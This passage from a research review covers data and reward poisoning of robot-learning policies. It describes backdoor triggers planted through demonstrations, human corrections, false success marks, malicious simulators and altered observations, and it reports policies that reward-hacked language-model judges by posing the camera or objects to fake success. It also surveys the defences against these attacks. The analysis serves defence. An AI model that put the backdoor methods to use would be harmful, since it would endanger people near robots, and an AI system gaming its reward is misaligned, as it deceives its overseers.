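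*When the World Lies* (2026) has the closest experimental evidence. It planted a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, then fine-tuned the model on clean data and trained a new policy through it. The table shows the new policy's return without and with the trigger when the fine-tuning used the full set of clean data. The clean control went through the same fine-tuning but never had a backdoor.

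| Size of the fine-tuning steps | Backdoored: without / with trigger | Clean control: without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 952 / 17 | 957 / 955 |
| 10 times larger | 811 / 65 | 863 / 846 |
| 30 times larger | 648 / 670 | 156 / 121 |

With small fine-tuning steps, the new policy performed well until the trigger appeared, then failed almost completely, although the attacker had never tampered with the policy. Only the largest steps eliminated the difference between performance with and without the trigger, and they also ruined performance in the clean control. The experiment used a world model rather than a VLA, but it shows that a new policy can inherit a backdoor from a larger network it depends on. If that network were frozen, it would not receive the fine-tuning that might weaken the backdoor.

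RECAP updates the whole VLA, but every round of training starts again from the same pretrained version. If that version contains a backdoor, each round starts with the backdoor at full strength, even if earlier rounds had weakened it. Ten rounds would therefore weaken the backdoor no more than a single round on the same final set of recordings.

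## What happens when human corrections during practice are wrong?

Wrong corrections can slow a robot's training or leave it with a worse policy than it started with. *ROVE* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on two tasks. A policy that imitated every correction did worse on both than one trained on demonstrations alone. The harm depends on whether the algorithm copies a correction or judges it by its results. Several recent methods reduce the harm from honest mistakes, but none of their tests included an operator who gave bad corrections on purpose.

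### Why corrections carry extra weight

Operators take over when the robot is failing, so corrections cover situations that the demonstrations rarely include. Suppose a plug's prongs caught on the rim of the socket in 2 of 20 demonstrations and in 8 later takeovers. Corrections then make up 8 of the 10 human examples of how to handle a caught plug. If the operator pressed down in all 8 takeovers instead of sliding the plug sideways, at most 2 human examples show the right motion.

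Corrections are also scarce, and some algorithms compensate by reusing them more often. HIL-SERL does this by putting them in both of its buffers. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider this extra sampling a key reason why such systems work. *PAKT* (2026), which lets a person correct the arm by guiding it by hand, also puts corrections in both buffers.

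*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that adding corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. RECAP assumes that the corrections are accurate.

### One bad correction in RECAP and HIL-SERL

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts correct inconsistently, yet RECAP labels every correction as positive. Suppose an operator takes over with the prongs on the rim and presses down for one second (50 steps). The critic predicts 900 remaining steps before the press and 930 after it, so the advantage is −50 − 930 + 900 = −80. RECAP would label this action negative if the robot had chosen it, but labels it positive because a person did, so the VLA learns to reproduce it as a good action.

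A few wrong corrections can change the policy's behaviour. In the earlier example, 10 slides and 9 presses had positive labels, so the trained policy slid 53% of the time. Adding ten corrections that all press down raises the positive presses to 19 and lowers sliding to 10/29, or 34%. If the critic had labelled those ten presses as it labelled the robot's own, sliding would have fallen only to 50%. These figures are calculated from the labelling rule, not measured. The critic never relabels corrections, so only new data can reduce their effect.

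HIL-SERL treats the same mistake differently because its policy objective has no term that rewards imitation. If pressing down leads to failure, it earns no reward, and the critic's estimate for pressing should fall. If the operator presses first and then slides the plug in, pressing gets some credit, but less than sliding straight away would. *ROVE* lists both RECAP and HIL-SERL among methods that assume good corrections, but that description fits RECAP better.

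In HIL-SERL, takeovers can inflate the critic's estimates even when the correction is perfect. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that existing methods treat all the steps of a successful, corrected episode alike, and so credit the wrong actions. Suppose the robot knocks the plug onto the rim, and the operator takes over and inserts it on the 11th step. At a discount factor of 0.97, the critic learns that being on the rim can be worth about 0.74. If the network extends this estimate to the policy's own actions there, knocking the plug onto the rim appears to be worth about 0.72, although the policy can't yet free it.

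### How often do people correct badly?

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people familiar with teleoperation to supervise a simulated robot arm while it trained with HIL-SERL's method. Each person supervised three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 40,000 corrected steps. To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy and critic for each task.

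Because discounting makes a later success worth less, the researchers could convert the critic's estimates into lost time. At γ = 0.97, a Q of 0.54 means the reference policy would need about 20 more steps, and a Q of 0.40 means it would need about 30.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrections in which the human's action was better than the robot's | 51.8% to 69.9% |
| Steps to the goal after a correction, compared with the best action | 3.16 times as many |
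| The same measure for demonstrations | 1.91 times as many |
| Takeovers that made slower progress than the reference policy | 83.0% |
| Takeovers that moved the robot further from success | 30.1% |

The first result is not far above the 50% expected if people's actions were no better than the robot's. Some of the remaining corrections may still have been sound, because the reference critic can underrate a correction that follows a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues use such differences in strategy to explain why the critic rated the final policy's actions above the human ones. Participants also worked from two camera views on a screen, which may have made them clumsier than they would be beside a real robot.

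The study found that people usually step in after progress has stalled, not at the first bad action. When they took over, the robot's latest action was typically no worse than its actions at other times. A correction may therefore start from a situation that earlier mistakes have made difficult.

### Using corrections as hints

Q-OIL, the method developed in this study, treats a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. It gives each corrected step a small bonus and uses a weak imitation term to pull the policy towards the human's action.

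The bonus could easily teach the robot to make mistakes that bring help. At 0.1 per step, a ten-step takeover is worth about 0.88, nearly as much as a real success, and an ordinary critic would pass that value back to the mistake that caused the takeover. Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes all future value from the first, so the bonus never reaches earlier steps. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus also appears in a smaller share of the training batches.

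On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the same method without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%, though each method had only ten attempts at pouring. In simulation, the researchers also replaced the human with policies of varying skill. Most methods, including those that imitate, learned well from a perfect policy's corrections. As the corrections got worse, Q-OIL still did better than the other methods.

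### Judging corrections by their results

*ROVE* deals with the time people need to adjust after taking over. Its operators wore a motion-capture suit and a virtual reality headset to control a humanoid's whole body and hands. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hands back at first, because their own posture didn't quite match the robot's.

ROVE divides each corrected episode into the robot's attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It gives a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation, so the critic scores the fumbling before that point as a failure. The training loss also gives more weight to outcomes better than the critic predicted. If half the recordings from some situation have a return of −100 and the other half −500, an ordinary critic would estimate −300, while one that counts better-than-predicted outcomes nine times as heavily would estimate −140.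 A recovery with a return of −250 is above the first estimate but below the second, so a merely adequate correction no longer counts as a good example.

The VLA then trains with positive and negative labels, as in RECAP. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. ROVE had a higher average success rate than RECAP, but its critic also learned from videos of people, so the treatment of corrections may not explain the whole difference.

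Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, let the critic set the strength of each correction. The target weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(Q_policy − Q_human))

where Q_human is the critic's estimate for the correction and Q_policy its estimate for what the policy would do now. The robot therefore relies less on old corrections as it improves. However, if Q-values stay between 0 and 1, the target can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. Even a correction that the critic considers worthless keeps more than a third of the weight of an ideal one.

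### Trusting consistent corrections more

SiLRI, a method by Zhao, Jin and colleagues, uses agreement between human actions as a sign of quality. People moved in much the same way each time they picked up a decorative knot, but their movements varied widely when they tried to hang it on a small hook, which suggests they were less sure what to do.

SiLRI trains a network to predict the average human action in each situation and the spread around it. The policy then minimises

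[−Q + λ × (distance from the average human action)²] / (1 + λ)

where λ depends on the situation. It rises when the policy strays further than the human spread allows and falls when the policy is within that limit. At λ = 3, imitation gets three-quarters of the weight, and at λ = 0, only the critic matters.

In tests on real arms, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it reached a steady 100% after an hour. As poor corrections accumulated, HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, fell to 40% on the same task. On another task, removing SiLRI's imitation term delayed learning by about 13 minutes but led to a similar final result. Fixing the term's weight at 0.5 made early learning fast, but performance dropped when more flawed corrections arrived.

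The researchers also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% with both operators, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63% and varied much more. This is direct evidence that SiLRI tolerates an unskilled operator, but the comparison used only one training run per operator and didn't include HIL-SERL.

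Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, apply the same idea to each part of an action. In their phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections varied about threefold between the arm's joints, so one limit for the whole action would be too loose for some joints and too tight for others. BEE predicts how a person would change the VLA's proposed action, then measures the policy's distance from that prediction as

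average over action dimensions of (difference / human spread)²

Suppose the policy differs from the predicted correction by 2 millimetres sideways and 2 millimetres vertically. If human corrections have a spread of 1 millimetre sideways and 4 millimetres vertically, the sideways difference counts as 4 and the vertical one as 0.25, so the policy is much freer to change its vertical movement.

Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for the RL token method given the same amount of robot data. The VLA alone scored 38.8%. To test more directly how to use corrections, the researchers trained the policy on the raw human actions instead of BEE's predictions. It did much worse at hanging up a snack packet, and they concluded that the raw corrections were too inconsistent to copy. They note that BEE's estimates are less reliable where corrections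 are sparse, and they have not yet tested it with several operators.

### Allowing for late takeovers

Some algorithms ignore what the operator did and learn only from the operator's decision to step in. RLIF, for example, penalises the action just before a takeover. If the operator reacts a second late, the penalty falls on a harmless action instead of the mistake.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this timing varies. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions shifted by over a third of a second between viewings. For the second operator, 13% shifted by more than 3.3 seconds.

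GAINS trains critics to predict a range of possible returns instead of one average, and discards the most optimistic estimates when calculating training targets. During practice, the robot considers several actions and picks the one with the best predicted returns at the low end of its range. For example, it would prefer an action that always returns 4 to one that returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, even though the second has a higher average of 4.5. The researchers report a 22% higher success rate than RLIF, and up to 43% better recovery from failures in simulation.

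### What if the operator is malicious?

The studies above cover clumsy, hesitant, inconsistent and late corrections, but a malicious operator could make the same harmful correction every time and choose the moment carefully. The table gives the likely effects, which are inferred from how the algorithms work, not measured.

| Method | What it relies on | Likely effect of consistent, harmful corrections |
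|---|---|---|
| RECAP | All corrections being good | The policy imitates them |
| SiLRI and BEE | Agreement between corrections | The policy stays closer to them than to honest, varied ones |
| GAINS | Takeovers following mistakes | The policy avoids the good actions that the operator interrupts |
| Q-OIL | Corrections being useful hints | The policy explores them, with a weak pull towards imitation |
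| ROVE and OHP-RL | The critic's estimates | The harm is smaller if the rewards are correct |

SiLRI's protection against honest error could also help an attacker, because it keeps the policy closer to the human's actions when those actions are more consistent. In the published settings, the limit on the squared distance from the human action is 6 times the human spread plus 0.1. A spread of 0.2 gives a limit of 1.3, and a spread of 0.02 gives 0.22, about a sixth as much. If the critic keeps giving a higher value to a better action outside that limit, λ keeps rising, and it has no fixed maximum.

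Methods that rely on the critic should resist corrections that visibly cause failure. They would work less well against an operator who also marks failed attempts as successes, or whose corrections complete the task but scratch the plug. An operator could also try to plant a backdoor by giving harmful corrections only when a particular object, such as a red cup, is on the table.

A limited literature search found no experiment with deliberately harmful corrections during practice. In the closest work it found, by Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker supplies recordings of safe movements rather than the harmful ones a malicious operator would supply. Q-OIL's simulated test with weaker policies is closer in one respect, because a fixed policy probably repeats its mistakes more consistently than a person does, but those policies were meant to complete the task.

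## How can rewards and sensor inputs be corrupted during practice?

An attacker can corrupt practice by falsifying the reward or by altering what the robot senses while it trains. A false reward can make further training help the attacker. Most published attacks of this kind need deeper access than poisoning demonstrations does. Marking failed attempts as successes would need very little access, but no one appears to have tested this on a robot.

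### When demonstrations define the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations, so deceptive demonstrations change the robot's goal, and more practice makes the robot better at pursuing the wrong goal.

In the University of Waterloo thesis *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah (2025) measured the effect in two small grid worlds. In CliffWorld, the learner has ten moves to reach a goal worth 10 points. It loses 10 points for stepping off a cliff and 1 for every move. Four Rooms is larger, allows 50 moves, and has one hazard, which deducts only 3 points.

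Each dataset of 1,000 demonstrations mixed skilled demonstrations with either deceptive or random ones. The deceptive demonstrator earned as little true reward as possible while keeping its average visits to different kinds of situation within a set distance of the skilled demonstrator's. The same limit applied to the random demonstrator.

In CliffWorld, making 10% of the demonstrations deceptive lowered the trained policy's true return about as much as making 50% of them random. A formula in the thesis helps to explain this. The algorithm looks for a policy whose average visits match those in the data, so if the true reward depends only on visits,

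return after training = (1 − δ) × skilled return + δ × deceptive return

where δ is the deceptive share. Suppose the skilled demonstrator averages 10 points, the deceptive one −30 and the random one 2. A 10% deceptive share gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and a 50% random share also gives 6. The damage grows in proportion to the share, so a few demonstrations can do a lot of harm only if each one is very bad.

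The limit on visits determines how harmful the demonstrations can be. Under a tight limit, neither random nor deceptive demonstrations did much harm. As Alipanah loosened the limit, the harm from random demonstrations leveled off, while the harm from deceptive ones kept growing. Some deceptive demonstrations went along the cliff edge or over it, which a person watching would probably notice even if the average visits looked normal.

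The damage was milder in Four Rooms, which the thesis attributes to the larger space, longer episodes and smaller penalties. In both worlds, the attacker knew the true reward, the rules of the environment and the skilled demonstrations. The results therefore describe a worst case for one algorithm in a simple setting. They don't show how much harm a less informed attacker could do to a robot with cameras and continuous movements.

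### How false success marks change the advantage

Suppose that a plug's prongs catch on the rim of the socket in 100 recorded attempts. The robot presses down in 50 of them and succeeds 10 times. It slides right in the other 50 and succeeds 35 times. An attacker then marks 30 of the failed presses as successes. Ignoring discounting, the estimates change as follows:

| Estimate | Honest marks | 30 false marks |
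|---|---|---|
| Q for pressing down | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Q for sliding right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| V, the average | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Advantage of pressing down | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Advantage of sliding right | +0.25 | −0.05 |

Training now makes pressing more likely and sliding less likely, although the attacker changed no marks on the slides.

To make pressing look better than sliding, the number of false marks has to exceed

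(Q for sliding − Q for pressing) × number of presses

which is 25 in this example. If the robot had pressed only 10 times and succeeded twice, six false marks would be enough. But the policy would then press more often, and honest marks on the new attempts would correct the estimate. After 50 more presses with honest marks, the apparent success rate would fall from 80% to 30%. The attacker therefore has to keep falsifying marks, unless the false ones apply only to a rare situation. If they were all on attempts with a red cup on the table, ordinary attempts would not correct them.

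Changing a single success-or-failure label can affect a lot of training data. RECAP's penalty for failure lowers the return from every step of the episode, so relabeling a 200-step failure as a success changes 200 of the critic's training targets. These effects are calculated from the training rules, not measured.

### Poisoned rewards in recorded data

The best measurements of deliberate reward poisoning come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on recorded data. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) studied an attacker who can change the rewards in a dataset but doesn't know which algorithm the developer will use. Their attack raises the rewards for actions a bad policy would take and lowers the rewards for actions good policies would take. They limited the total change to the amount needed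 to reverse the sign of 30% of the rewards.

They tested it on six datasets of simulated running, walking and hopping robots:

| Rewards in the dataset | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct | 81.4 |
| Random 30% with the sign reversed | 69.1 |
| Poisoned by the new attack | 55.2 |
| All with the sign reversed | 16.5 |

About four-fifths of the drop caused by randomly reversing rewards came from one hopping dataset, and the other five scores barely changed. This agrees with the earlier finding that some offline methods tolerate random reward errors. Choosing which rewards to change did more harm for the same total change, but not in every case. On one running dataset, a simpler attack cut the score from 44.3 to 1.7, while the new attack cut it only to 37.8.

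Reversing every reward reduced five of the scores to 17 or less, but a walking robot still scored 67.7, compared with 81.8 when the rewards were correct. Its data came from a single policy of medium skill, so the recordings probably contained few examples of very bad behaviour for the false rewards to favour. A survival instinct like the one Li and colleagues described would produce this result.

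The attacker needs access to the whole dataset, which a contributor of a few recordings would not have. A follow-up, *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), considers a malicious data provider with only limited access. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the fixed limit on each change with an overall budget, which makes the attack harder to detect.

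*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives exact conditions under which an attacker with a limited budget can or cannot make a learner adopt a chosen policy. The conditions apply to problems where rewards and the effects of actions are linear functions of known features. Some tasks are intrinsically robust, meaning that the attack needs a very large budget even against an ordinary algorithm with no defences. The plug example gives a rough idea of why, since an attacker has to change more rewards to reverse the order of a good action and a bad one when the true gap between them is wider.

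### When a network judges the robot

Developers increasingly use learned reward models, networks that score an attempt from camera images and the instruction. These models can reward the wrong behaviour even without an attacker. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used scores from a reward model called Robometer to train policies to open a cabinet's middle drawer. They trained other policies with the simulator's record of whether that drawer was open, then tested both kinds on a real arm.

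| Reward used in practice | Right drawer, simulation | Only wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real arm | Only wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training with Robometer had worked. Testing the reward model's accuracy would also have reassured them, because when given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

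Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which scales each behaviour's probability in proportion to exp(reward / β). If opening either drawer scored 0.8 and every other failure scored 0.2, then at β = 0.5 success would rise from 17% to 33% and opening the wrong drawer from 14% to 27%, while the other failures would become less common. On a second task, stacking cubes, the researchers used this reasoning to predict in which of three arrangements training would make the robot choose the wrong cube more often. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

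An attacker who could choose the objects in the workspace might deliberately create such an arrangement without altering any data. The experiments had no attacker, so this is an inference from their results.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) found more extreme failures when general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and versions of Gemini, supplied the reward. Some policies learned to position the camera or objects so that the model reported success, but the true success rate stayed near zero. *RARM* (2026) reports that its reward model still tracked progress after its developers added glare, a green tint or a black box to the images of one successful attempt. These changes were ordinary disturbances rather than patterns designed to mislead the network.

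Deliberate attacks on reward models have so far focused on image generators and language models, and no published study appears to have poisoned a robot's reward model. *BadReward* (2025) poisoned a reward model for image generators by altering images, without control over the human preference labels. For language models, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that, in a simplified version of a popular training method, each reversed preference label pushes training in a predictable direction.

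### Altered observations in video games

Other attacks insert a trigger into the policy's observations while it trains. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2024), poisoned only 0.002% to 0.003% of the training steps on four Atari games. The trained policies took the attacker's action every time the trigger appeared, and without it they kept 94% to 100% of their normal performance. In *Breakout*, showing the trigger on 0.47% of the steps cut the score by 85%.

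The attack needs so few steps partly because it targets moments when the attacker's action is much worse than the best one. The researchers also designed the trigger so that learning the game and learning the backdoor push the network's weights in similar directions. According to the gradient formula for clean training, ordinary practice should then strengthen the backdoor.

However, the attacker in the main version has extensive access. They can change the observation, action and reward at each chosen step, and they need a simulator of the game to estimate which moments matter most. The attack worked less well when the attacker couldn't change actions. The small percentage is also less striking because reinforcement learning uses so many steps. In a run of ten million, 0.003% would be 300 steps.

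### The TurtleBot3 experiment

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested BadRL and two other attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser distance sensor (lidar). The robot's policy used an image and 36 distance readings to set its forward and turning speeds. The task was to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

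The policies were trained in simulation before they controlled the real robot. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the robot made the attacker's chosen movement after seeing the patch. The table shows results for two related reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO.

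| Attack | Goal reached without patch, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Goal reached without patch, TRPO | Attack success, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| New attack (DGBA) | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

With PPO, the policy trained under the new attack reached the goal in 89.1% of trials without the patch, two percentage points below the unpoisoned policy. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal such a small difference.

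Huang and colleagues attribute the older attacks' poor results to the attacker's partial control of the input. A patch changes the camera image but not the lidar readings, which depend on where the robot is. The policy therefore receives the same patch with different lidar distances each time, and a response learned from one combination may not carry over to another. Changes in viewpoint and lighting add to the problem.

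Their attack trains the policy on many versions of the patch, produced by an image-generating network, and varies their size, angle and brightness. It poisons 5% of the training steps, chosen because their advantages are furthest from zero and so have the most influence on the policy. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

| Version of the attack, PPO | Goal reached without patch | Attack success |
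|---|---|---|
| Full attack, 5% of steps | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| One fixed patch design | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| No variation in size, angle or lighting | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Steps chosen at random | 90.2% | 51.6% |
| 10% of steps | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| 15% of steps | 81.6% | 89.4% |

Poisoning more than 10% of the steps added little to the attack and made the robot noticeably worse at its normal task.

Varied patches worked better on this robot, but the lidar may not be the reason. No test removed the lidar or held its readings constant, and variety could also help the policy recognise a patch that looks different through a real camera. The paper also doesn't report how often an unpoisoned robot makes the same movements near the patch. Chance probably explains little of the new attack's result, since the weakest attack scored only 21.3% under the same conditions with PPO.

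Continuous movement may be another reason for the older attacks' poor results. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), SleeperNets made policies take the attacker's action 100% of the time on four Atari games, where a policy chooses from a short list of actions. An adapted version succeeded at most 7.5% of the time on three standard simulated robots with continuous movements, so the attack was already weaker before it reached a physical robot.

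The new attack also needs more access than the TurtleBot3 paper's threat model allows. The paper describes an attacker who can only insert patches into a small part of the training data and can't change the reward. But the training procedure includes an extra update that pushes the policy towards the attacker's chosen movement whenever the patch is present, and someone who could only edit images could not add that update.

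### A malicious simulator

Rathbun and colleagues also developed an attack in which the attacker publishes a simulator that developers use for training. The developers' own code calculates the rewards, and the attacker can neither see nor change them.

The simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the policy doesn't respond with the attacker's action, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and executes random movements instead. Random movements usually earn less reward, so the policy learns that the attacker's action is the best response to the trigger. Every reward correctly reflects what happened in the simulator, so checking the reward code would not expose the attack.

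On three standard simulated robots, with the trigger in 1% of steps, the poisoned policies' actions were close to the attacker's in 92% to 99% of triggered observations. Without the trigger, they performed about as well as unpoisoned policies. The researchers then transferred poisoned policies to two real robots. When the trigger was present, one robot accelerated into another at a crossing, and the other turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. These examples show that the backdoor can transfer to hardware, but they don't measure how often it does.

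### How much access does each attack need?

The table compares these attacks with the poisoned demonstrations in the earlier imitation experiments.

| Attack | What the attacker controls during training | Amount altered | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned demonstrations | The recordings they supply | About 1% to 20% of demonstrations | Simulated and real arms |
| Deceptive demonstrations (Alipanah) | The recordings they supply, with full knowledge of the task | 10% of demonstrations in the main result | Grid worlds |
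| False success marks | The marks on attempts | Depends on how common the bad action is | Nothing yet |
| Reward poisoning (Xu and colleagues) | The rewards throughout a dataset | Equivalent to reversing 30% of rewards | Simulated robots |
| BadRL (Cui and colleagues) | Observations, actions and rewards | 0.002% to 0.003% of steps | Video games |
| TurtleBot3 attack (Huang and colleagues) | Images and some of the policy's updates | 5% of steps | A real wheeled robot |
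| Malicious simulator (Rathbun and colleagues) | The simulator | Trigger in 0.3% to 1% of steps in the main tests | Games and simulated robots, with examples on two real ones |

Among the attacks with results on real robots, poisoned demonstrations need the least access. The attacker can supply them once, before training begins, without access to the developer's computers. The publisher of a malicious simulator doesn't need that access either, but has to persuade developers to train with the software. BadRL and the TurtleBot3 attack require the attacker to interfere while the policy is learning.

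A person who marks the robot's attempts has about as much access as a demonstrator and needs no technical skill to corrupt the rewards. But by the arithmetic above, they would usually have to keep giving false marks throughout practice, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

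## Which defences work, and what do they miss?

Each defence works mainly against the kind of corruption it was designed for. Filters can remove clumsy or noisy demonstrations before training, but demonstrations that plant a backdoor may look good. The Q-filter, RPEX and the methods that discount poor human corrections act later, while the robot practises. Mathematical guarantees cover any kind of poison up to a set amount, but so far only in games and simulation. Detectors that monitor a working robot have caught most backdoor activations in some tests and almost none in others.

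### Scoring demonstrations by the robot's own results

A successful demonstration can still be a bad example. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe a person who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The person manages it, but the spoon is likely to slip when a robot copies the grip. Their method, Demo-SCORE, finds such demonstrations in four steps:

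1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let several saved versions of the policy, from different points in training, attempt the task, and mark each attempt as a success or failure.
3. Train small networks to estimate whether a moment comes from a successful attempt, using only the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. Each network trains on one version's attempts, and the one that best predicts the last version's results is kept.
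4. Average that network's estimates over each demonstration, discard the demonstrations below a threshold, and train a new policy on the rest.

The threshold is the network's average estimate over the attempts it trained on. If that average is 0.6, a demonstration that averages 0.45 is discarded and one that averages 0.75 is kept. Fewer than 100 attempts can be enough to train the network. In simulation and on real robot arms, policies trained on the kept demonstrations had success rates 15 to 35 percentage points higher than policies trained on all of them.

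Demo-SCORE relies on nobody falsifying the success marks, and on bad demonstrations causing failures in ordinary attempts. A habit of pressing down on the rim of a socket causes such failures, but a backdoor doesn't, because the red cup that triggers it is absent in step 2. The filter might still catch a crude poisoned demonstration by luck. If one shows the arm letting go of the plug in mid-air, and the robot sometimes fails in the same way, that demonstration could get a low score. These are inferences from the method, which Chen and colleagues designed to handle demonstrations of uneven quality rather than attacks.

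### Comparing the data with a small trusted set

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, start from a small set of recordings that someone has checked. A network estimates the probability d that a recording comes from this trusted set rather than from the main dataset. The cloning loss for each recording in the main dataset is then multiplied by

weight = d / (1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2

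A recording that the network can't tell apart from the trusted ones has a d of 0.5 and a weight of 1. At a d of 0.1, the weight is only 0.11. The trusted recordings set the weights, but the policy doesn't train on them.

The ratio estimates how much more common a recording would be in clean data than in the actual mixture. If a share α of the mixture is bad, the correct weight for a clean recording is at most 1/(1 − α), which is 1.25 when 20% is bad and 2 when half is bad. The upper limit of 2 is therefore high enough as long as no more than half the mixture is bad. Pandian and Baheri proved that, within that range, their bound on the policy's error need not depend on how much of the data is bad.

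They tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, corrupting 20% to 100% of the recordings with noisy observations or actions, shuffled next observations, or reversed rewards. With noisy observations, a walker trained with the method scored between about 6,000 and 6,500 at every level of corruption, while one trained with ordinary cloning fell from 6,500 to 4,500. With noisy actions, a runner trained with the method scored above 10,000 even when every recording was corrupt, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. Weighting alone can't easily explain this result, because no clean recordings were left to favour. The trusted set was large, at 20% of the expert recordings.

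None of these tests included a trigger. If the comparison used camera images, it might flag a visible trigger that never appears in the trusted set. But it would probably also reduce the weight of unpoisoned recordings from an unfamiliar kitchen, which the developer may have wanted to add. An attacker who got one recording into the trusted set could make similar recordings look safe.

### Why clean-label poison passes a quality filter

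An older idea is to train with statistics that a few extreme values can't distort. Suppose nine demonstrators move the plug 4 millimetres to the right in some situation and a tenth moves it 50 millimetres to the left. Training with squared error produces the average, 1.4 millimetres to the left, while training with absolute error produces the median, 4 millimetres to the right. RIQL limits the effect of extreme values on its critic in a similar way.

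The median helps only where most demonstrations are good, and a trigger creates a situation where most are poisoned. If a red cup appears in ten demonstrations and the robot drops the plug in all ten, then when the cup is there, the median action is to drop the plug. Giving less weight to unpredictable, high-entropy actions is also weak against triggers. The poisoned actions in *State Backdoor* were exact reversals of the correct ones, so they were about as predictable as good actions.

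Clean-label poison is even harder to filter out because the actions are good. In Kalra and colleagues' racing experiment, a trained driver chose every action, and the only tampering was a red square added to some of the images. A policy trained on those recordings drives well when the square is absent, so a filter that measures quality should keep them. Demo-SCORE's network doesn't receive images, so it would give a demonstration the same score with or without the square.

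### Limiting what any recording can change

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, don't try to identify bad recordings. Their method limits how far a given number of recordings can change the robot's behaviour, whatever those recordings contain:

1. Assign each recording to one of, say, 50 groups by a fixed calculation on its contents, so that changing one recording never moves another.
2. Train a separate policy on each group by offline reinforcement learning.
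3. At every step, let each policy vote for an action, and carry out the action with the most votes.

Suppose the prongs are on the rim and 50 policies vote. Adding one poisoned recording affects only its own group, so it can change at most one vote. The worst case is that each changed vote moves from the leading action to the runner-up:

| Votes changed | Slide right | Press down | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
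| None | 34 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 24 | 22 | 4 |
| 11 | 23 | 23 | 4 |

Each change can reduce the lead by at most 2, so K changes can't alter the result if the lead is greater than 2K. Here the lead is 22, so the robot still slides right after any 10 additions or removals. Replacing a recording counts as two changes because the old and new recordings may be in different groups, so the guarantee covers five replacements.

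This guarantee also applies to backdoors, because the software can count the votes for any camera images, including those that show a trigger. Bühler and Schutera needed only three poisoned episodes for their backdoor, and adding three to COPA's data could change at most three of the 50 votes. However, 30 poisoned episodes could change 30 votes, and even a unanimous vote is safe against at most 24 changes.

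Splitting the data is a serious drawback for robots, because a developer with 300 demonstrations would have about six for each of the 50 policies. If all 50 started from the same pretrained VLA, a backdoor in that model could also change every vote. Both problems are inferences from the design, since Wu and colleagues tested COPA only on two Atari games, *Freeway* and *Breakout*, and a simulated highway.

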